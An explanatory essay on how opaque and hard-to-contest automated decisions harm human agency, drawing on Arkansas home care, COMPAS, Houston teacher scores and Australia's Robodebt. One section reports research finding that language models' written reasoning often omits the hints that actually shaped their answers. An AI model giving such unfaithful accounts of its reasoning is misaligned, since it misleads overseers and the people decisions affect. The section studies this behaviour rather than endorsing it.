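# Automated decisions that cannot be questioned in time, and what they do to human agency

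## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions about people that officials or clerks used to settle, such as who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview, a seat on a plane or bail. An automated decision system is any software that makes such a decision or largely settles it, and the decision-subject is the person the decision is about. According to the law professors Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, American government agencies have turned to automated decision-making since about 2000, largely to contain costs. They cite a 2020 report by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues, who found that 45 per cent of the US federal agencies they canvassed were planning, piloting or using artificial intelligence or machine learning. Critics claim that automated decision-making undermines human agency,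 meaning people's capacity to act for their own reasons, plan their lives and influence decisions about themselves. This criticism is most serious where nobody can question a decision until it has taken effect.

Suppose Marta lives on a housing benefit and has no savings. On day 0 the benefit office's software suspends her payment. She gets a one-line letter telling her she no longer meets the conditions, and the caseworker she calls can see only that same line. She can't pay the rent due on day 14, and her lease lets the landlord end the tenancy for that. On day 90 a tribunal hears her appeal, finds that the software had matched her to another person's earnings, and orders the office to pay her what it owes. She gets the money, but by then someone else lives in the flat.

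Marta has plainly lost a home. The argument that she has also lost some of her agency goes like this:

1. The decision changes the decision-subject's position.
2. Neither the decision-subject nor the official who applies the decision can obtain the reasons for it.
3. The decision-subject can challenge the decision only after it has taken effect.
4. Agency requires being able to respond to the reasons for a decision before it takes effect.
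5. So the decision reduces the decision-subject's agency.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are factual. Anyone can check them by looking at the letter, the software, the caseworker's screen and the tribunal's calendar, and the answers will differ from one office to the next. Premise 4 is philosophical, and no calendar could settle it. (Philosophers who tie agency to acting on reasons will find it easier to accept than those who tie it to having decent options.)

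If premise 4 is true, missing reasons and a late challenge are each enough to cause the harm. If Marta had received a full explanation on day 1 but still waited until day 90 for a hearing, she would still have lost the flat, though she would have known exactly why. If the tribunal had sat on day 7 but nobody there could explain why the software had stopped the payment, she would have had nothing to respond to. An office that only improves its explanations, or only speeds up its appeals, has therefore not answered the argument.

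As worded, though, premise 4 is too strong. A landlord who picks another tenant changes an applicant's position, gives no reason and hears no appeal, but few people would call that a loss of agency. The premise needs a restriction, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, offers two candidates. The premise could cover only decisions over which governments hold a monopoly, since a person they turn down cannot try elsewhere. Or it could cover only decisions with stakes high enough that even a private firm owes some justification to the people it decides about. Marta's case meets both conditions, while a refused job application may meet only the second.

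The word "undermines" also implies a comparison with what came before. Caseworkers with paper files could suspend benefits without giving reasons too, and a common defence of automation is that human minds are also black boxes. The textbook chapter answers that software mostly takes over from bureaucracies, which had written rules, reasons on file and a way to object because individual officials' reasoning is hard to inspect and prone to error. That seems right, so the baseline is the office as it ran before, with whatever protections it really had. If that office was just as slow and gave no more reasons, then automation has undermined nothing, though that doesn't help Marta.

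The factual premises can all be true at once. Calo and Citron recount that in 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and used an algorithm instead. The new system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to get to the toilet. When the case reached federal court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and its developers and sellers could not or would not explain it. The court ordered the agency to stop using it, but the cuts had already happened. Calo and Citron rely partly on an interview with a legal-aid lawyer who fought the system, though they also cite the trial transcript for the officials' admission.

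### The systems and the people

Opacity is the state in which someone who needs the reasons for a decision cannot obtain or understand them. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, Rosenberg (1980) pointed out that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and what they need from it. Her example was an airline reservation system that is clear to the clerks who use it every day but far less clear to the analysts who have to modify it. A person can also understand a program in general and still lack the reason for one output. A University of St Andrews lecture, *What computers shouldn't do*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. You may know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov. Marta likewise needs the reason for a particular decision.

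Contesting a decision means demanding that someone revoke it because it was wrong or unjustified. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future, while the old one stands. Marta is contesting her decision. If the office told her how to qualify again in the spring, that would be recourse, but it would not help with the flat.

Three kinds of software could have put her in this position:

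- A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote down beforehand: if recorded earnings exceed the limit, stop the payment.
- A statistical model computes a score from patterns in past cases, such as the likelihood that a claim is fraudulent, and the office acts on scores above a cut-off.
- A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, builds up a text piece by piece, at each step calculating which piece is likely to come next. The office then treats the recommendation in that text as the decision.

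The textbook chapter divides the field a little differently, separating models that learn to copy human judgement, such as software that grades essays the way past graders did, from models that learn to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Both count as statistical models here. More important for the argument, many of the chapter's complaints already apply to hand-written rules. Programmers make mistakes when they translate a policy into code, or fill its gaps with their own judgement. The person can only supply evidence for which the software has a field. The chapter's example is the Arkansas amputee, whose form had a box for foot problems but none for a missing foot. So the claim about agency does not depend on advanced AI, and a critic who applies it only to machine learning leaves out some of its clearest cases.

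Marta's caseworker and the public may also lose agency. The caseworker is supposed to apply the decision, but with only one line on a screen, she cannot defend or correct it with reasons of her own. The public is meant to govern both of them through elections, legislation and open rule-making, and it loses some of that control if the software applies rules that nobody adopted.

Each of these losses can occur without the others. A court might reverse Marta's suspension within a week while the caseworker understands no more than before. Voters might knowingly choose a harsh and opaque system, in which case the public has exercised its agency in a way that harms Marta. Or a coding error might pay every claimant slightly too much, which harms none of them but means that the legislature no longer decides how much to spend. "Automation undermines human agency" is therefore at least three claims,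 and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

### Two durations

A challenge comes in time if it comes before the decision causes harm that a later correction cannot fully undo. That makes "in time" a comparison of two durations, both counted from the day of the decision. Call the time until the decision-subject has a usable answer *A*, and the time until irreversible harm *H*. The challenge is in time when

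*A* < *H*.

For Marta, *A* is 90 days and *H* is 14, so the office fails. A usable answer gives reasons she can follow and comes from somebody with the power to restore the payment, so the one-line letter she received doesn't count, however fast it arrived.

The office can satisfy the inequality by speeding up the hearing or by delaying the effect of the decision. It can hold the hearing by day 13, or leave it on day 90 and keep paying Marta until the tribunal rules, so that no rent goes unpaid. It can also combine the two, with a hearing on day 30 and payments until then. Halving the waiting time to 45 days without interim payments might be expensive, and Marta would still lose the flat. Continuing the payments also costs money, because the office will pay some people who turn out not to be entitled.

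Sometimes *H* is too short for any appeal to finish in time. Calo and Citron report that the US government's No-Fly List, a data-matching system meant to keep terrorists off planes, mistook people for others with similar names and caught military veterans and toddlers. The government would not tell people whether they were on the list or explain its decisions. A traveller at the gate has minutes, so only a check well before the journey or a rule that delays the consequence would help.

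Treating *H* as a single date is a simplification. Marta may be skipping meals from day 3, and a debt that looks repayable on day 20 may no longer be by day 60. It is sensible to set *H* at the earliest harm serious enough that back pay would not make up for it, though people will disagree about when that is.

### Where the claim comes from

The timing half of the argument is more than sixty years old. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He granted that people may sooner or later be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that understanding it may take longer than the machine takes to finish its task. Human criticism of the machine then "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

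Wiener noted that the same sort of problem arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He described a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt, because the owner learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage builds slowly, but the information reaches the owner even more slowly. Wiener also saw that the power to intervene is of little use without information, and compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. Marta is in much the same condition, because she has a right of appeal but no reasons to put in it. However, Wiener was thinking of operators losing control of game-playing programs and automated weapons, so applying his point to a citizen dealing with an office extends it,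 and much of the delay in Marta's case comes from the tribunal.

Twelve years later, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quoted Wiener's passage at length and said that the situation it described had arrived. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes military and government systems that teams of programmers had patched together over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left and no single person or small team could understand it. The organisation was therefore making decisions by rules that nobody explicitly knew, and nobody dared change the rules much for fear of breaking the whole system. Weizenbaum added that no human was any longer responsible for the output, so there was no basis for challenging "what the machine says". He recalled that his father used to settle arguments by declaring that "it is written",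 but a son could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree.

He expanded this into a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to a review by Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, its main theme is that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, that computers can never fully understand human problems, and that people should therefore not give computers tasks that require such understanding. That objection would apply even if Marta's office had explained everything to her on day 1. The book's ninth chapter is closer to the present claim, since its main point, by Buchanan's account, is that computer programs are hard to understand.

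Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, conceded that point but resisted the conclusion. He objected that the argument, pushed far enough, makes the worst human decision-maker preferable to the best possible program. He argued that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and that a competent manager understands the basis of the program's decisions and stays willing to override them. The two men agreed more than the review's tone suggests. In 1972 Weizenbaum had exempted Dendral, a chemistry program that Buchanan helped to build, because a user could check its knowledge against explicit theory. On both views, opacity comes from how people build and use software and is not a fixed property of computers, so Premise 2 has to be established separately for each system.

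*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) applied the claim to ordinary people's legal rights. Under American constitutional law, an agency owes a person notice and a chance to be heard, and both depend on clear reasons. Citron argued that benefit software was defeating both. Her later article with Calo summarizes the findings. Systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation and kept no audit trail, a record that would let somebody reconstruct the reasons for a decision. Review by judges helped less than one might hope, because people tend to defer to a computer's findings. The systems mostly followed fixed rules, and their errors were more often careless than malicious.

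Citron also argued that the public loses out, because programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and voters, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. Colorado's benefits system ran on more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public comment process. It ended Medicaid cover for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised, and it denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which violated Colorado law.

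Citron's proposed remedy was partly inquisitorial. Structured quality control would look for faults without waiting for individual appeals, doing some of the work that those appeals no longer can. If the checks come before the software goes live, they avoid the problem of the two durations for errors in the rules, because no payment has stopped yet. They would help much less with a wrong fact about one person, such as the earnings that Marta never had.

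## Why can nobody say how the decision was reached?

Suppose Marta's caseworker tries to find out why the payment stopped. The company that sold the software might refuse to show her how it works, or it might send her code that she can't read. A colleague who can read the code might find thousands of numbers, none of which stands for anything the caseworker could put in a letter. Or the vendor might know the formula, the data team might know where the earnings figure came from, and the policy unit might know the rule, but nobody knows how these fit together. Marta gets the same one-line letter in every case, but each case needs a different fix.

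*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016), a paper on classifiers such as spam filters and credit scores, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that comes from how machine learning works at scale. Institutional ignorance, where no one in the organisation knows the full explanation, should count as a fourth, because it can occur even when the software is simple and the vendor is open about how it works. Weizenbaum described it as early as 1972.

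Secrecy ends when a court orders disclosure or a buyer refuses to sign a contract without it. Training or an expert working for the claimant can make up for a lack of technical knowledge, but neither helps when a model is too complex for experts to follow. That problem calls for a simpler model. Institutional ignorance ends only when the office makes somebody assemble an account of how it reaches decisions and keep it up to date. An office that picks the wrong remedy, such as publishing the code of a model that nobody can interpret, can spend a lot of money and still leave Marta unable to find out how her decision was reached.

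### What Eric Loomis could not see

COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool that the company Northpointe developed for prison and probation services. It compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on a reference group, then scores three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided whether a judge may consider those scores at sentencing.

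Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS risk assessment, which rated him high on all three of its measures. The judge told him that the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community, ruled out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences with six years of confinement in total.

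Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that unless he could see how COMPAS weighed the facts about him and turned them into scores, he could not check whether he had been sentenced on accurate information, as due process requires. Northpointe treats those methods as trade secrets. The court refused, reasoning that he had seen the same copy of the assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). It said he could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

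Loomis could check the information entered about him, but not the rest of the calculation. He could have caught a form that listed 12 arrests instead of two, but not software that counted every arrest twice. A defence expert testified that the sentencing judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis said COMPAS treated his sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men, and neither could prove it.

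The justices were no better informed. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her dissent. She called the refusal a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

What the court did require was a set of limits and warnings. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, nor let them settle whether a person can safely live under supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

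- Northpointe has kept the weighting and the scoring method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate minority offenders too high (a dispute about neutrality more than about opacity);
- the comparison uses a national sample that nobody had yet checked against Wisconsin's population, and the tool needs constant monitoring;
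- the tool was meant for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

These warnings may well make a judge more careful, but they give the defendant nothing he could respond to, and the first one only states the problem.

The case is weaker evidence of harm than its fame suggests. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had been imposed that way. The Supreme Court concluded that the score had carried little or no weight. But the judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, and his later statement is the main evidence that they made no difference.

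### A secret the school district did not know either

Ten months later, a federal judge in Texas was much less willing to accept trade secrecy as a justification. Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average. The district divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the result to sort teachers into five bands, with those below −2 in the lowest. Its stated goal was to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

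Teachers facing dismissal have a right to the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained that the teachers had no way to show errors in their scores. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, withheld its source code from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores, and that any teacher who tried to reproduce her own would fail. The union's expert also failed, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Because of this secrecy, the district was ending careers over scores that it couldn't check itself.

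Even a proven mistake would have been hard to fix. The district told teachers that correcting one score meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge concluded from this that if each score depends on all the others, a teacher can verify hers only with the data behind every teacher's score.

He compared the case to an earlier one about two air traffic controllers, dismissed over urine tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. An appeals court had held that a description of the lab's general methods was not enough, and that the controllers needed a chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston teachers were arguably worse off, since chemists at least agree on how to detect cocaine. Nor did the judge think that protecting employees meant forcing SAS to give up its secrets. If a public body's secret algorithm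 is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. That puts the duty on the buyer, who can choose another product. (European courts have faced the same conflict under data protection law.)

The judge refused to throw out the teachers' due process claim before trial but did not find a violation, although Calo and Citron write that the court did. He dismissed the other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. So the policy was in legal trouble because teachers couldn't check the scores, regardless of how well the scores measured teaching. The parties settled in October 2017, before any trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The American Federation of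 Teachers, the national union, said in a press release that the settlement effectively ended firings based on the scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

The facts of the two cases help reconcile the rulings. Loomis could check the inputs to his score, and by the court's account the score hardly affected his sentence. The teachers could not check the data behind their scores, and the judge did not believe that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

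### Seventeen pages of code in Arkansas

The code behind the Arkansas home-care system was fairly easy to read, even though the system has become the standard example of an inscrutable algorithm. The state's Department of Human Services licensed the algorithm from InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition, and used it to sort disabled people into 23 categories. Brant Fries, a public health professor at the University of Michigan who built the original version, testified that it was 17 pages long and written in a basic language that any programmer could understand. A vendor translated it into its own software and calculated each person's weekly hours of care. Knowledge of the system was therefore split among the designers, the vendor and the assessors, while the department was responsible for explaining the result.

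The programme served about 8,000 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Plaintiffs in a later state case alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, as the Arkansas Supreme Court recorded in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Officials countered that many other people had gained hours, but recipients said the state could not produce figures for increases or cuts.

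At the federal trial in October 2016, legal-aid lawyer Kevin De Liban asked Fries to check the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. Calo and Citron recount that Fries found a mistake no one at the department had noticed, and that the state's lawyer admitted it. Fries agreed that there were probably more mistakes but could not offer a systematic way to find them. De Liban had worked out much of the system's logic himself by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help. According to the plaintiffs, this took hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars.

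His success suggests that a lack of technical knowledge is a real obstacle but can be overcome, at least where somebody hands over the code. It also makes the department's ignorance harder to excuse. Before it cut anybody's hours, the department could have asked Fries to check a sample of cases by hand, as he later did in the witness box.

Jacobs won less in federal court than many accounts suggest. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas agreed with her that the department's notices were inadequate, but rejected her claim that its system lacked ascertainable standards. Calo and Citron write that the judge barred the department from automating these decisions until it could explain them. In a later order on lawyers' fees, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), the judge called the claim she lost "the core of the case", though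 he noted that he had required a much fuller notice. An agency can therefore satisfy a court by improving its notices without changing its algorithm.

In May 2018, a state judge stopped the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm because the department had not followed its rule-making procedures. It had never explained to the public that software would replace human decision-makers. An earlier temporary order had protected only the named plaintiffs, according to the department. Problems continued after the algorithm was gone, and in 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 over further cuts in the same programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care cuts* (2023).

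Fries thinks the demand for intelligibility is misplaced. In IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article on the website of a Michigan health-policy institute to which he belongs, he grants that most people could not easily understand the algorithm and says that this is not a problem. His washing machine isn't simple either. A more complex formula can capture more of people's needs, and eventually the public has to trust that "a bunch of smart people" got it right. (He also says that he advised phasing in any cuts and letting staff adjust the results, and that Arkansas ignored him.)

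This is partly right, since few patients understand the statistics behind a drug dose. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes come out clean. Someone who loses 20 hours of care knows that the remaining hours are too few, but can't tell whether the formula was designed to allot so few or the software made a mistake, as it had with Jacobs. Trusting the designers doesn't help much, because the mistake may have come from the data or from the vendor's translation of the formula into software.

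Idaho built its own formula for disability budgets, cut some of them by as much as 42 per cent, and called the mathematics a trade secret. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) questioned the employees who had built the formula, each said somebody else was responsible. A federal court found that more than 18 per cent of the records used to build it were incomplete or unbelievable. The court also found that the agency knew up to 15 per cent of recipients would get too little money, but had never checked how many did. People could appeal, but the ACLU's legal director in Idaho said that those hearing the appeals didn't understand the formula either, and felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question its result.

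### Why a weight is not a reason

Complexity is a different obstacle because it can leave a decision unexplained even after full disclosure and review by a diligent lawyer. A statistical model stores what it has learned as weights, numbers that fix how strongly each input affects the result. In the simplest models, these weights are easy to read. If a fraud score adds one point for a recent change of address and two for irregular earnings, a caseworker can tell Marta that she scored three and why.

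Most of the models that people call black boxes first mix the inputs into intermediate quantities. Let *a* be 1 if the claimant has recently moved and 0 if not, and let *b* be 1 if her earnings are irregular and 0 if not. A toy model might compute:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

score = 3*h*₁ − *h*₂

A recent move raises the score from 0 to 3 for a claimant with irregular earnings, but lowers it from 0 to −1 for one with steady earnings. The weight on *a* is 1 in both cases, so nobody could tell from that weight whether the move raised or lowered the score. With only two intermediate quantities, anyone can work out the answer on paper, but a large neural network may have millions, each combining the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights until the model fits past cases, and doesn't require any intermediate quantity to match something people have a word for.

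Even if somebody traced the whole calculation, Marta would have trouble replying to it. "You earned €900 in March and the limit is €600" is a claim about her and a rule, so she can answer that she earned nothing or that the rule doesn't apply. "People who move house and have irregular earnings were often fraudulent in the past" may be true even if she is innocent. She can dispute the inputs, but the statement contains no accusation of wrongdoing for her to answer. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged a similar problem with COMPAS, whose violence scale can give a medium or high score to a young, unemployed person who has never committed a violent offence.

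The Arkansas code was readable, but it had a little of this problem too. Fries testified that statistical software had searched thousands of possible groupings for the one that best explained differences in cost. A programmer could say which category a person fell into and which answers put her there, but the category existed because it had fitted the data best.

### Can a language model give its own reasons?

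A language model can write out its reasoning in plain sentences before it gives an answer, and an office could copy those sentences into Marta's letter. But they would give the reasons for the decision about her only if they described what produced the recommendation. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and a fluent, sensible explanation can lack it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning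 mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the reasoning presented some other route to the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models, without hints, whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. They looked for models that consistently gave the same answer both times while arguing plausibly for each. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This result for Claude is compatible with the earlier one, because a model that rarely contradicts itself can still leave out something that influenced its answer. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about what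 an office would buy today.

The evaluation organisation METR added a qualification later in 2025. When it made the clues so difficult that a model had to work through them in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. This is encouraging for tasks such as a long calculation of Marta's entitlement, but less so for the influences a claimant would most want to know about, because a model can react to a foreign surname or a caseworker's hostile note without working anything out in writing.

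### Is the opacity necessary?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that offices usually don't need complex models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to the common practice of keeping a black box and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. The simpler model could replace the black box if the two always agreed. When they don't, the explanation is wrong for some people, who can't tell whether they are among them. (A counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have had to be different to change the decision, also doesn't show how the model works.) Rudin recommends using a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

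Rudin argues that a simple model is likely to be about as accurate as a complex one for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age, income or past convictions. Many different models usually predict about equally well on such data, she says, and with so many to choose from, at least one is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a rule list for the same task as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. In her opinion at the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, Abrahamson had cited a 2014 study with a similar result, in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well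 as COMPAS.

A broader test supports her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 sets of tabular data. In an additive model, each input makes a separate contribution that a user can plot as a curve. After 68,500 runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Benefit claims, loan applications and bail decisions mostly involve tabular data, so an office that insists on a black box for them ought to show that a readable model did worse. The finding does not extend to photographs or free text, where complex models have a large advantage, so an office that wants software to read Marta's letters cannot just use a rule list instead.

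An interpretable model also wouldn't have made every person in these cases better off. A young man whom Rudin's rules flag as likely to be arrested knows exactly why, but he can't change his age or sex. Such a model can also stay secret, if a vendor sells it on the same terms as COMPAS, or go unread, as those 17 pages apparently did in Arkansas.

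## Why does the challenge so often come after the harm?

Software that anyone could understand can still hurt people long before they can challenge it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded welfare payments back from hundreds of thousands of people, relied on arithmetic that most of them could have checked on a phone. Stopping it took more than three years and two Federal Court cases. Much of the delay came from the order in which the government did things, and agencies elsewhere have followed a similar order:

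1. Data match: the office compares two sets of records and picks out people whose entries disagree.
2. Default finding: it treats the mismatch as proof of an overpayment or fraud unless something turns up to contradict it.
3. Notice: it sends a letter with the result but no reasons, or none that would help anyone reply.
4. Immediate effect: it stops the payment or starts collecting the debt before it has heard from the person.
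5. Burden of proof: the person has to find evidence that the office is wrong.
6. Appeal: a tribunal can correct the decision, but this takes months and few people apply (as with refused health-insurance claims).

In Marta's case, *H*, the time until irreversible harm, was so short because the decision took effect immediately. A poor notice, a search for old evidence and a slow tribunal all lengthen *A*, the time until a usable answer. The match does no damage as long as somebody looks into the mismatch before acting on it. A clerk with two card indexes could follow all six steps, but only for a limited number of people, and software mostly removes that limit.

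### An income nobody earned

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. Her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), begins with a government that wanted to cut spending and had promised to be tough on welfare recipients. In May 2015 it adopted measures it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpaid benefits. It targeted 866,857 cases, from three financial years, in which a person's declared income differed from what employers had told the tax office.

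The Department of Human Services had compared these records for years, but its officers used to pick out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contact each person and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to give details. Robodebt cut out most of this work. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week telling people to go online and explain the difference. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then recorded a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received.

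By law, however, the benefit depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. Take Tom, who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses his job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. He declares all this correctly. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so averaging gives him an income of

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight.

To see what this does, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above A$300. (These rates are invented to keep the sums easy.) Tom earned nothing while on benefits, so he was entitled to the full A$500 each time, or A$6,500 in total. On an income of A$1,000 he would have been entitled to only

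500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = A$150 a fortnight,

or A$1,950 over the 13 fortnights. The software therefore records a debt of A$4,550, and the 10 per cent penalty that came with many Robodebts makes it A$5,005. Tom owes nothing.

The averaged figures add up to the right annual income, which may be why the method looked harmless. Averaging understates Tom's income while he was working by as much as it overstates it later. But the errors don't cancel out, because he wasn't claiming anything while he worked and so gets no credit for those fortnights.

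Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and people who need benefits for part of a year often don't earn steadily. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging serves students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Employers added to the errors by often reporting the whole financial year as the period of work when the job had lasted a few months.

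In late 2014, before Robodebt existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. A February 2015 briefing to ministers said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said it wouldn't, and left out averaging altogether. Officials had raised the problems and the method was simple, so the usual explanation for late challenges, that the technology was too complicated for anyone to see what was wrong, does not fit Robodebt. But the debt notices did not explain the method. Some people logged on and confirmed their annual income because it was correct, without any warning that the department would use their answer to claim a debt from them.

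### Five-year-old payslips

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if they can't. Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a person had been overpaid. Under Robodebt, a mismatch in income records was enough to raise a debt, and anyone who couldn't disprove the debt had to pay it.

This matters most for people who don't reply. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some had moved, and others had left welfare years earlier and no longer checked their government account. If the department writes to 1,000 people, 300 of whom owe nothing, and 60 per cent of those 300 stay silent, it records 180 false debts, even if it clears everyone else who owes nothing. If it had to get the fortnightly figures from employers first, silence would create no debts. According to the department's own figures, by 27 January 2017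 it had used its default method, averaging, to charge 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Replying was also difficult. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some former employees didn't want to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits. People could only ask employers for the pay records that the department had the legal power to demand. Department staff had also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

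There are respectable arguments for making recipients supply the evidence. Recipients know where they worked and have a legal duty to report their income, and an agency that has to investigate every case itself will miss some overpayments. These arguments are fairly strong when the agency asks about last month, but weak when it asks about a job from five years ago, gave people no reason to keep the records, and could get the answer more easily itself.

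### Losing at the tribunal and carrying on

People who received a Robodebt could apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but they needed to understand how the department had calculated the debt. Holmes called this "virtually impossible" from the department's documents. Some people managed it anyway, and tribunal members set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight.

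The department then corrected the debts in those cases and went on using the method. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, had ruled against the department in 2017. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, but an appeal to its upper level would have made the case public. By accepting its losses instead of appealing, the department kept other recipients from learning that they had a good argument.

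An office that makes the same mistake thousands of times can concede to the few people who fight and keep collecting from everyone else. If one person in 100 appeals and every appeal succeeds, 99 per cent of the false debts remain. When a recipient called Masterton took the department to the Federal Court in 2019, its lawyers told it that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defend the method. It then asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who told it in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings over exactly the same period. A second case, brought by a recipient called Amato, ended that November with a settlement and a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising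 debts on tax data alone.

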